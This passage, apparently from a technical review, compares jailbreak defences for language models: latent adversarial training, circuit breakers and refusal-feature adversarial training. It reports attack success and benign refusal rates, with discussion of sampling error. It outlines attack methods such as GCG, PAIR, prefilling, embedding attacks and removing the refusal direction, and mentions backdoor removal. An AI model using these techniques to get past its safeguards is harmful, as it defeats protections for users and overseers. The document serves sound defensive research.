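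Each version was trained three times with different random seeds and attacked in six ways. A direct request uses no disguise. AutoPrompt, like GCG, is a gradient-based search for added text. The many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, and here it was combined with GCG. StrongREJECT, a grader based on GPT-4o, judged whether each attack had worked. The table gives the averages in per cent, with the benign refusal rate calculated from the paper's compliance rate.

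| Model | Benign refusal | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.4 | 0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| with refusal training | 6.4 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| with R2D2 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| with embedding attacks | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| with embedding and latent attacks | 3.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
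| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| with refusal training | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| with embedding and latent attacks, untargeted | 0.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0 |
| with embedding and latent attacks, targeted | 0.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Targeted LAT beats plain refusal training. On Llama 2, all six attacks succeeded less often with LAT, and the model refused fewer benign requests. On Llama 3, refusal training alone achieved much of the improvement against prefilling (from 48.8% to 13.5%) and GCG (from 19.7% to 3.9%). LAT roughly halved the remaining prefilling rate and cut the GCG rate to under 1%. The two methods differed most against PAIR, where refusal training made Llama 3 slightly more vulnerable than before. LAT's extra benign refusals on Llama 3 came to about one request in 500. On this test set, then, LAT achieved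 combinations of jailbreak resistance and low benign refusals that refusal training did not, and its gains did not come simply from refusing more requests.

The ranking by benign refusals on Llama 2 is much less certain. The standard errors are 3.5 points for refusal training, 2.1 for R2D2, 2.8 for embedding attacks and 1.6 for LAT, so differences of one to three points between the methods could easily be due to chance. The results suggest only that none of the adversarial methods causes more benign refusals than refusal training does.

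R2D2 refused 6.2% of the harmless requests here, compared with 57.5% in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, which also imitated the style of harmful requests. The two evaluations used different requests and counted refusals differently, but the starting model probably matters most, because this R2D2 model was trained from a finished chat model rather than a base model. With the same starting model, searching over text or embeddings during training gave similar operating points. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG and AutoPrompt, which search over text as its own training does, while training with embedding attacks did slightly better against PAIR, prefilling and the many-shot attack.

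Training with embedding attacks takes much less compute than R2D2. By the paper's count, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while the embedding version needed 9 times as many, with or without latent attacks added. This count ignores batch size. Measured in GPU-hours, LAT used about 1/36 as much compute as R2D2.

### What do the latent attacks add?

The StrongREJECT figures give little evidence that perturbing the inner layers adds anything to perturbing the embeddings. PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 fell only from 3.0% to 2.5%, which is well within the error. The paper's best evidence for perturbing the inner layers is in its appendix, where the same attacks are graded with HarmBench's classifier, which counts many more answers as harmful. By that classifier, adding latent attacks to training on embedding attacks reduced PAIR's success rate from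 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. These differences are several times the standard errors.

Measured success rates depend heavily on the grader. PAIR succeeded on the original Llama 3 in 8.9% of cases according to StrongREJECT and 54.0% according to HarmBench's classifier. Neither figure can be assumed accurate. StrongREJECT was designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successes, but Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the answers and estimate that in some cases most of those it marked as successes were actually failures. The methods rank in broadly similar order under both graders. After targeted LAT, PAIR succeeded on Llama 3 in 3.3% of cases under StrongREJECT and 9.3% under HarmBench's classifier, compared with 14.3% and 60.3% after refusal training.

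The Llama 3 experiments did not include a version trained with embedding attacks alone, so the improvement there could come from either kind of perturbation. They did include an untargeted version, and removing the target made the model less robust. Prefilling succeeded against it 37.5% of the time and GCG 7.6% of the time, both worse than refusal training with no adversary. Prefilling starts the model off on a harmful answer, which is close to the state that only the targeted search produces in training, and this may be why the gap between the targeted and untargeted versions is widest for that attack.

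None of the six attacks perturbs embeddings or activations directly, so the results provide little evidence about whether the trained model would resist someone who downloads it and alters its activations with a larger ε than the developers used. The researchers also tried to jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand and found this relatively difficult, but presenting a request about a weapon as a follow-up to a history lesson worked. A real pupil might ask much the same thing, so it would be hard to train the model to refuse these disguised requests without also making it refuse some pupils.

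### How much does the benign test show?

GPT-4 was told to imitate the style of the harmful requests when it wrote the harmless ones, so the test is a reasonable check for the overfitting to phrasing that Xhonneux and colleagues found in R2D2. It is a weaker check for lexical overfitting, because requests can resemble harmful ones in style without sharing their topics or alarming words.

The refusal count comes from searching the answers for stock refusal phrases. This misses unusually worded refusals, as well as evasive or garbled answers that are equally unhelpful. Training on refusals written by Llama 2 probably makes the stock phrases more common, so the search may catch most outright refusals. It can also count partial refusals as full ones.

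The results for Llama 3 have a further weakness. The model refused none of the requests originally, and still refused none after refusal training. The rise to 0.2% is a good result for ordinary requests, and it rules out a collapse in which the model refuses every command. But requests that the original model never refused are presumably far from the boundary between what it answers and what it declines. That boundary could move far enough to catch many borderline requests before any of these were affected, so the 0.2% figure is very little help in predicting results on XSTest.

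Sheshadri and colleagues have published their refusal-trained and latent-trained Llama 3 models, so others can run harder tests on them. Later papers have retested both retention variants and report conflicting benign refusal rates for the released model, robust-llama3-8b-instruct.

The capability scores suggest that targeted latent adversarial training reduces capability somewhat even where the refusal rate barely moves. On Llama 3, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3% and MT-Bench from 0.839 to 0.829 on the paper's scale of 0 to 1. The MT-Bench loss is within the error, but the MMLU loss is probably real. Refusal training left both scores almost unchanged, at 63.9% and 0.836. The untargeted version also lost almost nothing (63.6% and 0.836), so the small loss came with the version that resisted the attacks. On Llama 2, MMLU fell by only one point, but MT-Bench fell from 0.633 to 0.586. Most of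 that drop appeared only when latent attacks were added, as the score with embedding attacks alone was 0.622.

These results also come from single settings of a method that is difficult to tune. In the paper's experiments, training data, layers and perturbation size all strongly affected the results, and combining LAT with R2D2 made training unstable. The paper does not report how attack success and benign refusals change together as ε grows, which is needed to draw LAT's part of the frontier. All the models tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

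### Are the harmful abilities gone?

The case for perturbing activations began with the idea that ordinary fine-tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues used two other problems to test whether LAT does better.

One was backdoors, hidden triggers that make an otherwise harmless model behave harmfully. The researchers took five models with known backdoors and tried to remove these by preference training, without using the triggers. A reward model then scored each model's answers with its trigger present, giving safer answers higher scores. After ordinary preference training, the scores still ranged from −12.7 to −1.3. With LAT they ranged from 0.0 to 2.8, and MMLU fell by less than a point. Here LAT suppressed a behaviour that developers could describe only roughly, as would be the case with an unknown jailbreak.

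The other problem was unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case of biology and cyberattacks. The researchers then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Without LAT, this closed on average 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. With LAT, it still closed 59.9%. The researchers say only that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. But two examples could hardly have brought back so much knowledge if LAT had removed it, which suggests that many of those mechanisms survive, at least for knowledge, and that LAT makes them harder to reach.

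## Circuit breakers: disrupting the representations behind harmful answers

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations and teaches the model to refuse regardless. Zou and colleagues instead disrupt the activations, which they call representations, that the model uses to produce a harmful answer. Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they start from the idea that ordinary training leaves harmful abilities in place behind a refusal, and they extend this criticism to adversarial training. However an attacker gets past the refusal, the model has to compute a harmful answer before it can write one, so disrupting that computation should work against any attack. Zou and colleagues call such methods circuit breakers and mainly test one called representation rerouting.

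### How representation rerouting works

Training uses two sets of text. The harmful set consists of short harmful requests with harmful answers, all written by an uncensored language model. It excludes any that overlapped heavily in wording with HarmBench's standard requests, because HarmBench was reserved for testing. The retain set consists of UltraChat conversations and the prompts from XSTest. XSTest therefore can't serve as an independent test of these models.

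Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a text that opens with one may not evoke the activations that rerouting is meant to disrupt. For this model, the training data therefore also included harmful answers with the requests removed. The retain set also included refusals of harmful requests, so that training would leave the model's existing refusals intact.

At each step, the training program runs both the original model and the model in training on a batch from each set. Let a₀(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and a(x) those of the model in training. On a harmful text h, the rerouting loss is

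L_reroute = max(0, cos(a(h), a₀(h))).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising this loss turns the activations away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The loss is then zero, so nothing pushes them any further. On a text u from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

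L_retain = ‖a(u) − a₀(u)‖.

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

where α is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start, almost all the weight is on rerouting. By the last step the two weights are equal, at α/2 each. Training thus concentrates on disrupting harmful activations early on and pays more attention to preserving benign ones later.

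Zou and colleagues apply the losses at layers 10 and 20 and train small add-on matrices in the layers up to layer 20. A run has 150 steps with batches of 16 and takes 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. R2D2's run used about 384 times as many GPU-hours.

### No simulated attack, and sometimes no refusal

Rerouting is so quick because it doesn't search for attacks. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all search for a perturbation that makes the model fail and then train on it. Rerouting only needs examples of harmful text, so its authors describe it as independent of the attack. The loss uses no attacks, but they chose their training settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

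Rerouting depends on the kinds of harm in the training data. The authors divided the harmful set into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. On Llama 3, attack success was between 0% and 8.2% in the category used for training, but it reached 80.1% in one of the others. The highest figure on Mistral was 41.4%. A developer who uses rerouting has to anticipate harms rather than attacks, which is probably easier because developers usually have a list of what the model shouldn't help with.

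The methods also differ in what the user sees. R2D2's toward loss trains the model to write a particular refusal. The rerouting loss only pushes the activations away from their original direction, without specifying any text, so a model whose circuit breaker triggers may produce gibberish. In one example, the researchers forced Mistral to begin its answer with the opening of drug-making instructions that disguised the drug's name. The model began a harmful answer but switched to gibberish before it revealed anything dangerous. When the name was not disguised, the activations changed direction while the model was still processing the forced opening.

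Gibberish is fine as a reply to an attacker, but for someone with a harmless request it is worse than a refusal because it doesn't show that the model has declined. The authors suggest that a separate program could detect from the model's activations that a circuit breaker has been triggered, stop the answer and display a message instead.

The rerouting loss was applied to the harmful requests as well as to the answers to make the models more robust, which could also increase benign refusals. The circuit breaker may then trigger while the model reads a request, before it starts to answer. If so, part of the protection depends on how a request sounds, as it does with ordinary refusals.

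### Attack success

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests. They scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier and checked the results by hand. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. TAP-T reuses prompts that TAP found by attacking another model, and the multilingual attack translates the request into six languages.

| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
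|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human templates | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
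| Activation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers cut average attack success by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama 3. The Mistral model with circuit breakers did better than R2D2 in eight of the ten conditions, with the largest leads against TAP-T and prefilling. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against the multilingual attack. The reasoning behind rerouting applies most directly to prefilling, which skips the refusal and starts the model on a harmful answer. Prefilling succeeded 84.9% of the time on the original Llama 3 and 3.3% of the time with circuit breakers.

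PAIR still succeeded against the Mistral model on 23.3% of requests. Someone who tried all the attacks would therefore succeed on at least that share, more than twice the average. The figures for the embedding attack are much too low. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested both published models and found that a stronger embedding attack succeeded on every request. Excluding the embedding attack, the average on Llama 3 still falls from 33.4% to 3.2%.

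The authors also tried rerouting on a model that can call software functions, such as one that sends an email. On 100 harmful requests, rerouting cut the share of harmful calls from 58% to 8%. When the attacker forced the answer to begin with a function's name, rerouting cut the share from 82% to 14%, while a system prompt asking for safe behaviour only lowered it to 78%. The model handled ordinary function calls as well as before, but the authors don't report how often it refused harmless ones.

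### Refusals of ordinary requests

To measure benign refusals, Zou and colleagues took 500 non-toxic English requests to GPT-4 from WildChat. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. The R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the requests.

These percentages represent small numbers of requests. If two models refuse shares p₁ and p₂ of n requests, and their answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

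√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

Mistral's refusals rose from 10 to 17, an increase of 1.4 percentage points (standard error 1.0). The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.4, so the increase is within sampling error. Llama 3's refusals rose from 11 to 31, an increase of 4.0 points (standard error 1.3). Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase.

Each model answered the same 500 requests, so their refusals could have been compared request by request, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends and which is a more sensitive test than comparing totals. If the Mistral model with circuit breakers refused the ten requests that the original refused and seven more, all seven changes went in one direction, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If the two models mostly refused different requests, the rise from ten to seventeen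 could easily be due to chance. Zou and colleagues give only the totals, without error bars, so Mistral's result doesn't rule out that circuit breakers increase refusals of benign requests.

The method of counting refusals adds some uncertainty. For the original models, the authors searched the answers for typical refusal words. For the circuit-breaker models, they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, which is high for gibberish. They were right to count broken answers as refusals, since these are useless to the user. But the extra check can only add refusals, and it may have miscounted some ordinary answers with unusual wording.

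Searching for refusal words is an unreliable way to measure refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for typical refusal openings with a judge's verdicts on more recent models. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judge 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%, because that model refused more conversationally. Errors like these would matter less when comparing two versions of Llama 3, provided that both phrase their refusals in the same way.

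The paper notes that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests, far more than any of the paper's own models. But Claude comes from another company with its own policies, so the comparison doesn't show how many refusals rerouting adds. Llama 3 refused nearly three times as many requests after rerouting as before. The increase amounts to one request in 25, and the requests were ordinary ones, not chosen to cause false alarms.

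R2D2 is also a poor comparison here because it was trained from the Mistral base model, not from Mistral 7B Instruct, the model the paper groups it with. The difference between 2.0% and 10.6% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, nor does the difference in MT-Bench scores (7.60 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 6.00 for R2D2). Mazeika and colleagues had found a much smaller MT-Bench gap between the same two models. Zou and colleagues may have copied R2D2's score from that earlier work but scored Mistral again themselves, which would exaggerate the gap.

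### Rerouting against probes at the same refusal rate

The figures so far don't show whether rerouting distinguishes harmful requests better or just makes a model stricter. The strongest evidence comes from comparing rerouting with another defence at the same benign refusal rate.

The other defence is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained two kinds, one linear and one a small neural network, on the same harmful and retain sets they used for rerouting. While the original model writes its answer, the probe scores every token, and if any score exceeds a threshold, a refusal message replaces the answer. They set the thresholds so that the probes would refuse about as many WildChat requests as the model with circuit breakers. The table gives the results in per cent.

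| | Llama 3, linear probe | Llama 3, neural probe | Llama 3, rerouting | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, neural probe | Mistral, rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign refusal | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| No attack | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Human templates | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
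| Embedding attack | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average attack success | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 19.0% for the linear probe on Mistral, but its own rows average 17.2%.)

On Llama 3, rerouting let through fewer attacks than either probe in all five conditions, and its average was less than half that of the better probe. All three defences refused 6.2% of the WildChat requests and used the same training data and starting model, so none of these factors can explain the difference. Rerouting also did better with the doubtful embedding attack excluded, letting through about 1.5% of attacks on average, compared with 7.1% and 5.5% for the probes.

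The Mistral results are closer. The neural probe did better than rerouting against human templates and the embedding attack. Rerouting had a lower average mostly because of its results on TAP-T and on requests with no attack.

The authors caution that the probes faced weaker attackers, who didn't know about the probe. Against the circuit-breaker models, GCG and the embedding attack used gradients computed through the weights that rerouting had changed. An attacker who searched for text that fools both the model and the probe would presumably succeed more often than the table shows. This makes rerouting's lead over the probes more convincing, but it also means that the attack success rates reported for the probes are too low to use as estimates of real security.

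A larger limitation is that the refusal rates match only on WildChat. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests and found that a threshold set on one collection of requests doesn't carry over to another. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breakers retrained on multi-turn attacks also had trouble with such prompts, refusing far more borderline benign requests than the original models did. If the probes and circuit breakers in the comparison had been matched on borderline requests instead, the gap might have been larger or smaller.

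Probes may also be an easy defence to beat. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared several monitors that read activations with the models' own refusals. With thresholds set to flag as many benign prompts as the model refused, the monitors worked no better than the refusals. The probes in the circuit-breaker experiment did a somewhat different job, because they followed the answer as the model wrote it. Still, a developer can't tell from a win over probes whether rerouting would beat CAT or latent adversarial training at the same refusal rate.

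### What the training data and the target change

Zou and colleagues also retrained Llama 3 with parts of the data left out. They averaged attack success over six conditions rather than ten. On this measure, the full method had an attack success rate of 2.5%, and its MT-Bench score was 8.0.

Without the refusal examples in the retain set, attack success fell to 0.6% and the MT-Bench score fell to 7.7. Removing them therefore trades answer quality for robustness. The refusal examples keep some activations on harmful requests from changing, so removing them presumably lets rerouting disrupt the model more. The authors don't report this version's refusal rate on WildChat, so it isn't clear whether the lower MT-Bench score comes from refusals, gibberish or weaker answers.

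By contrast, leaving out the harmful answers that came without requests raised attack success from 2.5% to 5.8% and the MT-Bench score only from 8.0 to 8.1. Including these answers therefore more than halved successful attacks while lowering MT-Bench by only 0.1 points, which looks much more like an improvement in the trade-off than a change in strictness.

One variant of circuit-breaker training pushed harmful activations towards a fixed random vector, as the unlearning method RMU does, instead of turning them away from their original direction. On Mistral, this lowered average attack success from 7.0% to 2.8% but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. On Llama 3, the training failed to converge.

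### Has the frontier moved?

Zou and colleagues say their work is the first to convincingly show that a technique can significantly improve the trade-off between capability and harmlessness. They base this claim mainly on Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Attacks on Cygnet had an average success rate of 0.8%, and only the embedding attack succeeded at all. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on a set of six knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9% against 68.8%).

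The claim holds on those two axes, because Cygnet is better than the original model on both. But the paper doesn't separate the contribution of circuit breakers from that of the other methods. It also reports no benign refusal rate for Cygnet, so we can't tell whether Cygnet improves the trade-off between attack success and benign refusals.

Rerouting on its own cut attack success on Llama 3 tenfold and left capability almost unchanged. The model's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 68.8% to 68.3% on the six tests. However, it also refused more benign requests than the original. The probe comparison suggests a real shift in the trade-off between attack success and benign refusals, because rerouting reached a combination of the two that two other defences with the same data did not.

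The experiments don't compare circuit breakers with further refusal training. The models that the paper labels "refusal trained" are the original chat models, without any fine-tuning on refusals of the requests in the harmful set. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, further refusal training alone made Llama 3 much more resistant to prefilling without adding any benign refusals. This simpler method might therefore achieve some of what circuit breakers do. Measuring how much would require fine-tuning Llama 3 on refusals of the same harmful requests, adjusting the settings until it refused 6.2% of the WildChat sample, and running the same attacks.

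## Refusal-feature adversarial training and two later variants

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT. Like latent adversarial training, ReFAT perturbs the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It always removes the refusal feature, the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests, so it doesn't have to search for a perturbation. Unlike Zou and colleagues, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared their method with further refusal training on the same harmful requests.

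### The refusal feature

Yu and colleagues build on work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who proposed that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in activation space. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer on the last token of a request x, where the model is about to start its answer. Given a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones, the refusal feature at that layer is the difference between the two average activations:

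r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} a(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x∈B} a(x).

For their analysis, the authors took 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 500 ordinary instructions from another collection, Alpaca. To remove the feature from a request, they scale r to length 1, call the result r̂, and replace a(x) with

a(x) − (r̂ · a(x)) r̂ + c r̂,

where c is the average of r̂ · a(x) over the harmless requests. Along this one direction, a harmful request now looks like a typical harmless one, and nothing else about its activations changes. The constant c matters because Llama 3's activations on harmless requests are not centred near zero along r̂. When the authors simply set the component to zero in early tests, the model's performance suffered.

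### Do jailbreaks work by suppressing it?

If jailbreaks succeed by weakening the refusal feature, removing that feature imitates a jailbreak with little computation. Yu and colleagues tested whether GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates weaken the feature in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each attack, they took the HarmBench requests on which it succeeded and measured the average shift it caused in the model's activations. In all but the earliest layers, the shift pointed away from the refusal feature far more than chance would explain.

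They also reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the feature at its average value for undisguised harmful requests, and nearly all of them failed. The same intervention barely changed MT-Bench scores, which fell from 7.24 to 7.07 on Llama 3 and rose slightly on Gemma. A model that refused everything would have scored much lower, and its refusals would have revealed little about how jailbreaks work. The experiment would still be more convincing with a control that held an unrelated direction fixed.

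Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with six attacks, all of which weakened the refusal feature, by up to 83%. Removing the feature without any jailbreak also sharply raised harmful compliance in four models. Other studies they cite have found several features involved in refusal, but the remaining ones evidently don't keep a model safe when this one is removed.

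### Training without a search

R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training need gradients because they don't know in advance which change will make the model comply. ReFAT assumes that it does know, so it only has to run the model on some requests and average the activations. Training minimises

L = −w · E[log p(s | a(x) − r)] − (1 − w) · E[log p(s | a(x))] − E[log p(b | u)].

Here s is a refusal of the harmful request x, and b is a normal answer to the harmless request u. The weight w is the share of the time that training removes the feature, set to 0.5 in the paper. Subtracting r moves the average harmful request to the position of the average harmless one. The subtraction applies only to harmful requests, and only in about the last three quarters of the layers. Because the direction changes as the model's weights change, it is recomputed every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless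 requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

ReFAT has no away loss, so it needs no harmful answers. Its training data included 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from the data that Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers, plus 150 harmless prompts from XSTest.

A training step takes 1.5 forward passes through the model on average and one backward pass (the pass that computes gradients). R2D2 takes 2,566 and 6, and CAT and latent adversarial training take 11 of each. In total passes, ReFAT is therefore about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2 and 9 times cheaper than CAT. (The paper's figure of 1,700 for R2D2 matches the forward passes alone.)

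The ReFAT paper also argues that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. It compares the feature with 99 random vectors of the same length and finds that features from the last few layers are among the most damaging of the 100. This is weak evidence, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a random vector will rarely have much effect on refusal. A gradient search might well find a more damaging perturbation, so the case for ReFAT has to rest on how the trained models perform.

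### ReFAT against refusal training

With w set to zero, the loss reduces to plain refusal training on the same data, which Yu and colleagues used as their baseline. The attack success rates below are percentages averaged over three judge models and 400 harmful requests. The benign refusal rates come from the paper's XSTest compliance rates, which the same harm classifiers scored. In the "feature removal" attack, someone who has the weights removes the refusal feature while the model runs.

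| Model | Benign refusal | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| with refusal training | 3.6 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| with R2D2 | 9.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 |
| with CAT | 3.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| with latent adversarial training | 2.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
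| with ReFAT | 2.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| with refusal training | 11.6 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| with R2D2 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| with CAT | 16.4 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| with ReFAT | 11.6 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 10.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
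| with refusal training | 11.6 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| with CAT | 12.1 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| with ReFAT | 11.3 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

On Mistral, ReFAT resists jailbreaks better than refusal training does, though both models refuse 11.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. ReFAT lowers GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 16.6% and halves PAIR's, and AutoDAN and the human templates also succeed much less often. The gap can't come from greater strictness on XSTest, since the refusal rates are equal, or from better data, since both models started from the same weights and trained on the same requests and answers.

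The match between the two models' refusal rates is inexact because the test used only 100 held-out XSTest prompts. If the models' refusals are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about nine points either way. But even if ReFAT did refuse nine points more, refusing an extra 9% of prompts at random would lower GCG's success rate only from 57.5% to about 52%, far above ReFAT's 16.6%.

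100 prompts are far too few to rank the methods by benign refusals. The refusal rates of the original Llama 3 and the versions trained with refusal training, CAT, latent adversarial training and ReFAT were all within 1.6 points of each other, and those of the four Gemma models were within 1.3. Only R2D2 stands out. Its refusal rate was 12.4 points higher than the original Mistral's, which is hard to attribute to chance, and 7 points higher than the original Llama 3's, which is borderline.

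Yu and colleagues also repeated Xhonneux and colleagues' test on 5,700 MMLU questions. The ReFAT versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma refused 0, 2 and 6 questions, and no model using another method refused more than 15. This confirms only that ReFAT doesn't make a model refuse everything.

The comparison with R2D2 and CAT is less fair than the one with refusal training. ReFAT was tested with several values of w and several choices of layers, while R2D2 and CAT were run on their default settings after small changes often made the results much worse. The paper acknowledges that a more careful search might have produced better trade-offs.

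### Where latent adversarial training does better

On Llama 3, GCG succeeds more often against ReFAT (13.3%) than against latent adversarial training (9.1%), but PAIR succeeds less often (11.5% versus 20.7%). The models' benign refusal rates differ by less than one prompt. Averaged over the four attacks that alter only the text, the success rates are close, at 7.8% for ReFAT and 9.0% for latent adversarial training. Someone who tried every attack would succeed on more requests against the model with latent adversarial training, because PAIR alone works on a fifth of them.

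The largest difference is in feature removal, which succeeds 10.4% of the time against ReFAT and 45.0% of the time against latent adversarial training. ReFAT trains on almost exactly this perturbation, much as R2D2 trains on GCG, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that neither method trains on. The latent-trained model is also the one that Sheshadri and colleagues released, with its own training data and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

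Refusal training did almost nothing against GCG on Llama 3 here, although it had worked well against the same attack on the same model in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments. The apparent benefit of an adversarial method therefore depends a good deal on how well the researchers' refusal training worked.

### What one direction leaves out

Yu and colleagues looked at GCG attacks that still broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3. The added text often pushed the model into unusual language. In one case the model apologised in Italian and then supplied the code for an attack on a website, and in another it gave the harmful answer in slang. They note that these contexts are very different from the Alpaca instructions they used to compute the refusal feature, and suggest computing it from a more varied set of requests.

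Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSEP* that methods like ReFAT have another weakness, because they tie a model's robustness to a direction estimated from one set of prompts during training. If the weights are public, an attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts, at another layer or from another token, and remove that instead. ReFAT recomputes its direction as training proceeds, which may help a little, but it removes only one direction at a time.

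Later methods remove the feature in more varied ways. *DeepRefusal*, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Coalson and Hong find a refusal direction and train the model to refuse without it. They then repeatedly find the direction the model now relies on and train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed. They report an average attack success rate of 1.6% across six attacks and an average benign refusal rate of 11.5%.

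### LATPC: training first, loosening afterwards

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) change which part of the refusal feature to remove, then try to undo the extra refusals after training. They call the method LATPC.

The training stage resembles ReFAT. It computes the difference between the activations on paired harmful and harmless requests, but subtracts only some of its coordinates:

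a(x) → a(x) − λ M ⊙ D.

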